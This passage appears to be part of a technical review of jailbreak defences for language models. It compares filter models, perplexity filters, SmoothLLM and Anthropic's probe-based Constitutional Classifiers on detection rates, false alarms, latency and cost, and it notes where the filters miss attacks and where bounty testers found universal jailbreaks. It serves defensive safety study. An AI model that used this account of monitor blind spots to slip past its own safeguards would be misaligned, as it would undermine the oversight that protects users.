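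The six filters include Llama Guard, OpenAI's moderation service and o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. The test did not include any of the four defences by name, but using o3 to check answers resembles LLM Self Defense, because both use a general-purpose model without special training for the task.

The results for Mistral 7B are useful for studying overlap because PAIR, TAP and AutoDAN succeeded on at least 94% of requests to it. Nearly every answer was therefore harmful, and a filter that let one through had made a mistake. The column for independent errors is the product of the two preceding columns:

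| Filter | Attack | Prompts missed | Answers missed | Both missed, if independent | Both missed, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | PAIR | 13% | 24% | 3% | 9% |
| Llama Guard | TAP | 13% | 31% | 4% | 8% |
| Llama Guard | AutoDAN | 33% | 19% | 6% | 13% |
| OpenAI moderation | PAIR | 27% | 22% | 6% | 18% |
| OpenAI moderation | TAP | 29% | 66% | 19% | 28% |
| OpenAI moderation | AutoDAN | 51% | 53% | 27% | 37% |
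| o3 | AutoDAN | 77% | 14% | 11% | 5% |

For Llama Guard and the moderation service, the second check helped less than it would have if the two checks' errors were independent. Some requests were apparently hard for the filter to recognise from either the prompt or the answer. With o3, the two checks complemented each other. o3 missed most of the AutoDAN prompts but caught 86% of the answers, and it caught 98% of the answers to PAIR. These results are good recent evidence for the premise of LLM Self Defense, at least when the filter model is strong.

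Xin and colleagues conclude that at least one filter can detect nearly every jailbreak technique they tested. This doesn't mean that a developer could simply install all six. They also ran the filters on the original requests without any jailbreak:

| Filter | Harmful requests flagged | Harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation | 77% | 5% |
| Llama Guard | 96% | 6% |
| InjecGuard | 47% | 6% |
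| GradSafe | 97% | 12% |
| o3 | 99% | 14% |
| PromptGuard | 100% | 100% |

PromptGuard, a small classifier from Meta, caught almost every attack prompt because it flagged almost everything. Blocking whatever any of the six defences flagged would block every harmless request in the test. Without PromptGuard, the other five would block about 36% of harmless requests if their errors were independent, and at least 14% even if their errors overlapped completely.

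Wang and colleagues got nearly the opposite result with PromptGuard. In their test, it let through 94% of the TAP prompts aimed at Llama 3 and flagged few harmless prompts. PromptGuard labels text as harmless, injection or jailbreak, and the results differ possibly because Xin and colleagues counted both injection and jailbreak labels as detections, while Wang and colleagues counted only jailbreak labels. A classifier that has no information about who wrote a text can mistake an ordinary user's instruction for an injection.

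Xin's study measured false positives on unusually sensitive requests, such as one for a tutorial on how bomb technology has developed, so the rates should be lower on everyday traffic. Some of the requests labelled harmless are also debatable. One asks how to remotely access a cash machine, and blocking it is not clearly a mistake.

The attack results are also limited, because most of the attacks were not designed to get past filters and the published table contains at least one impossible figure. It reports that PromptGuard flagged 99% of the PAIR prompts aimed at GPT-4o, yet that 29% got past both its checks. The study is evidence that many published jailbreaks are easy to detect, but not that filters would stop an attacker who prepared for them.

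### Delay, memory and false alarms

Wang and colleagues tested how defences affect harmless use, with ordinary instructions from AlpacaEval and prompts from OR-Bench that look harmful but aren't. Most defences added no more than half a second. The perplexity filter added a negligible delay and SmoothLLM a moderate one. GuardReasoner, a filter model that reasons step by step, was among the slowest and used the most memory, but it stopped the most attacks.

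Checking a prompt is usually faster than checking an answer with the same filter model, because the system doesn't have to wait for the answer. Checking the prompt can also save time when the filter blocks an attack, since the target model can stop writing. Ordinary users rarely benefit from this because their prompts usually pass.

SmoothLLM needed no extra graphics memory in this test because it uses the target model and a keyword list. The perplexity filter needed more because Wang and colleagues loaded a separate copy of Llama 2 7B to score the prompts. Jain and colleagues avoided this by scoring prompts with the target model. However, SmoothLLM does require extra computation, because the target model has to answer every prompt several times.

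The perplexity filter had the lowest false positive rate on OR-Bench. The prompts there have alarming subjects but are mostly ordinary sentences, so a perplexity filter is unlikely to block them. This doesn't contradict Jain's 9%, which came from a different filter, threshold and set of prompts. The result also shows that different defences inconvenience different users. A perplexity filter is more likely to block a programmer pasting code, while a filter for harmful content is more likely to block a historian asking about a massacre.

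Wang and colleagues publish most false positive rates only as rescaled scores, from 0 for the worst defence to 1 for the best. The worst rate was 22.1%. If the perplexity filter's rate was close to zero, SmoothLLM's score of 0.49 corresponds to a false positive rate of about 11%. Some of those refusals may have come from Llama 3 itself, which can refuse harmless prompts without any defence.

Reading the answer together with the prompt reduced false alarms. WildGuard, a trained filter model, blocked more than 10% of OR-Bench prompts when it read only the prompt, and less than 5% when it also read the answer. A question that sounds dangerous often gets a harmless answer, and a filter that reads both can then let the exchange through.

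In a ranking of 13 configurations, the perplexity filter came ninth and SmoothLLM twelfth. The ranking gives equal weight to delay, memory, false positives and two measures of security. As a result, the perplexity filter ranks above GuardReasoner even though the filter barely reduced attacks on Llama 3. SmoothLLM's low place also depends partly on the doubtful ActorAttack result. A developer would do better to set limits on delay, memory and false positives, then compare the defences that meet them.

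Xin and colleagues report much larger differences in delay. For a prompt and answer together, Llama Guard took 0.028 seconds, OpenAI's moderation service 0.455 and o3 7.22. Their text gives these figures in milliseconds, but their table gives seconds, which is far more plausible for a model like o3 that reasons before it answers. GradSafe, which calculates gradients, took 40.67 seconds.

Each check with o3 cost about \$0.0096, so checking a million prompts would cost about \$9,600, while checking only the 90,000 flagged in the earlier example would cost about \$860. The test used multi-turn attacks, so shorter ordinary prompts would probably cost less to check. The saving is only worthwhile if the first filter flags the attacks that o3 needs to check.

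### How trained classifiers differ

A trained classifier learns from labelled examples to tell harmful content from harmless content. Perplexity filtering and SmoothLLM don't learn this distinction, while LLM Self Defense and AutoDefense use instructions and a general-purpose model's existing ability to make it. A trained classifier also outputs a score, so its developer can choose a threshold that keeps false positives below a target.

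Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers learn from synthetic examples based on a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language. The rules might allow help with college chemistry homework but not with making chemical weapons. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the developers can change the rules and generate new training data to cover a different threat. They also train the classifiers on varied versions of the examples and large amounts of harmless text to reduce false alarms.

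The answer classifier checks the target model's answer as it is being written, so the user doesn't have to wait for a complete answer as with LLM Self Defense or AutoDefense. The system can stop an answer partway through if it becomes harmful. But checking repeatedly gives the classifier many chances to raise a false alarm, just as a windowed perplexity filter can raise one on any window.

Cunningham and colleagues address that problem in their newer system, which starts with a linear probe. The probe uses the target model's activations, the numbers it calculates internally while processing text. At token $t$, it combines the activations $\psi_t$ into a score with learned weights $W$ and a constant $b$. In training, it averages the scores over the last $M = 16$ tokens:

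$$\bar z_t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=0}^{M-1}\left(W^\top\psi_{t-k}+b\right).$$

One odd token therefore has less effect. A second difficulty is that the training labels cover whole conversations, while many harmful conversations begin harmlessly. Training gives the error at each token the weight

$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\bar z_{t'}/\tau}},$$

where $\tau$ controls how strongly the weight is concentrated on the highest scores. The probe can then give a harmless opening a low score without much penalty, even if the conversation later becomes harmful. In a harmless conversation, the same weighting heavily penalises a high score at any point.

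The probe adds very little computation because the target model calculates the activations anyway. For a 27-billion-parameter model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

Combining the probe with an external classifier also worked better than combining two external classifiers. On about 7,000 saved conversations from people trying to break the system, the scores of the probe and the external classifier agreed less closely than those of the two external classifiers. This fits the layering example, since a second check is most useful when it makes different mistakes from the first. Cunningham and colleagues chose the best weighting using the test data, which favours the combination, but equal weights did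 almost as well.

### Classifiers in deployed systems

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* says that the first generation of classifiers cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%, but increased computing costs by 23.7% and the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. The rise in refusals on real traffic was not statistically significant, according to Anthropic's earlier account.

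In the newest system, the probe checks every conversation and sends suspicious ones to an external classifier. The probe has a weight of 0.55 in the final score, and the classifier has 0.45. The system ran for a month, from December 2025 to January 2026, as a shadow deployment, scoring real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic without controlling what users received. The probe sent about 5.5% of that traffic to the classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05%.

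At those rates, a million prompts would lead to about 55,000 closer checks and 500 refusals, compared with 90,000 refusals in the perplexity example. The comparison is not entirely fair to the perplexity filter, because Anthropic's classifiers screen for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which most users never mention. The four jailbreak defences are meant to cover many other kinds of harm too.

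Cunningham and colleagues compare four versions of the system. They count a serious vulnerability when an attack gets sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions, where an answer must score at least half as well as one from an unguarded model:

| System | Relative computing cost | Serious vulnerabilities found | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
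| One classifier for prompt and answer together | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The cost of a two-stage system is roughly

$$c_1 + e\,c_2,$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the costs of the two stages and $e$ is the share of traffic that reaches the second. In the third version, the small classifier costs a third as much as the larger one, which checks about 10% of traffic. The total is therefore about $0.43c_2$, and the small classifier accounts for 77% of it. Replacing it with a nearly free probe that sends on 5.5% reduces the total to about $0.055c_2$, which matches the reported eightfold saving. Anthropic puts the extra cost of the final system at roughly 1% of the computation needed to run Claude Opus 4.

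The improvement for ordinary users is less certain. Anthropic reports an 87% drop in refusals by comparing 0.05% with the 0.38% from the first study. But the older design refused only 0.073% in the newer comparison, so the drop there is about a third. The two intermediate versions refused even fewer prompts. The probe alone also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the external classifiers, so researchers may be refused more often than the average suggests.

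The evidence on security is stronger than for most tests of the four jailbreak defences, because people spent an estimated 1,700 hours trying to break the final version of the system. They found one serious vulnerability, but no universal attack, meaning one that got sufficiently detailed answers to all eight questions. One vulnerability is too little data to show that the final version is safer than the two before it. Expert attackers outside the bounty programme did find universal attacks on the final version, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

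OpenAI also uses a two-stage design, according to Cunningham and colleagues. A fast classifier first checks whether a conversation is about biology, and a second one, which uses more compute, then examines the relevant conversations. Unlike Anthropic's first stage, which looks for harmful exchanges, OpenAI's checks only the topic, so a biology student would often trigger the second check but would get a refusal only if it found a problem.

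Anthropic's descriptions of its deployed classifiers don't list perplexity filtering, SmoothLLM, LLM Self Defense or AutoDefense as components. Google tested a perplexity filter and a variant of LLM Self Defense on Gemini, but that doesn't mean either became part of the product. Other companies may use one of the four without announcing it, since a perplexity filter or an extra question to a filter model is easy to add.
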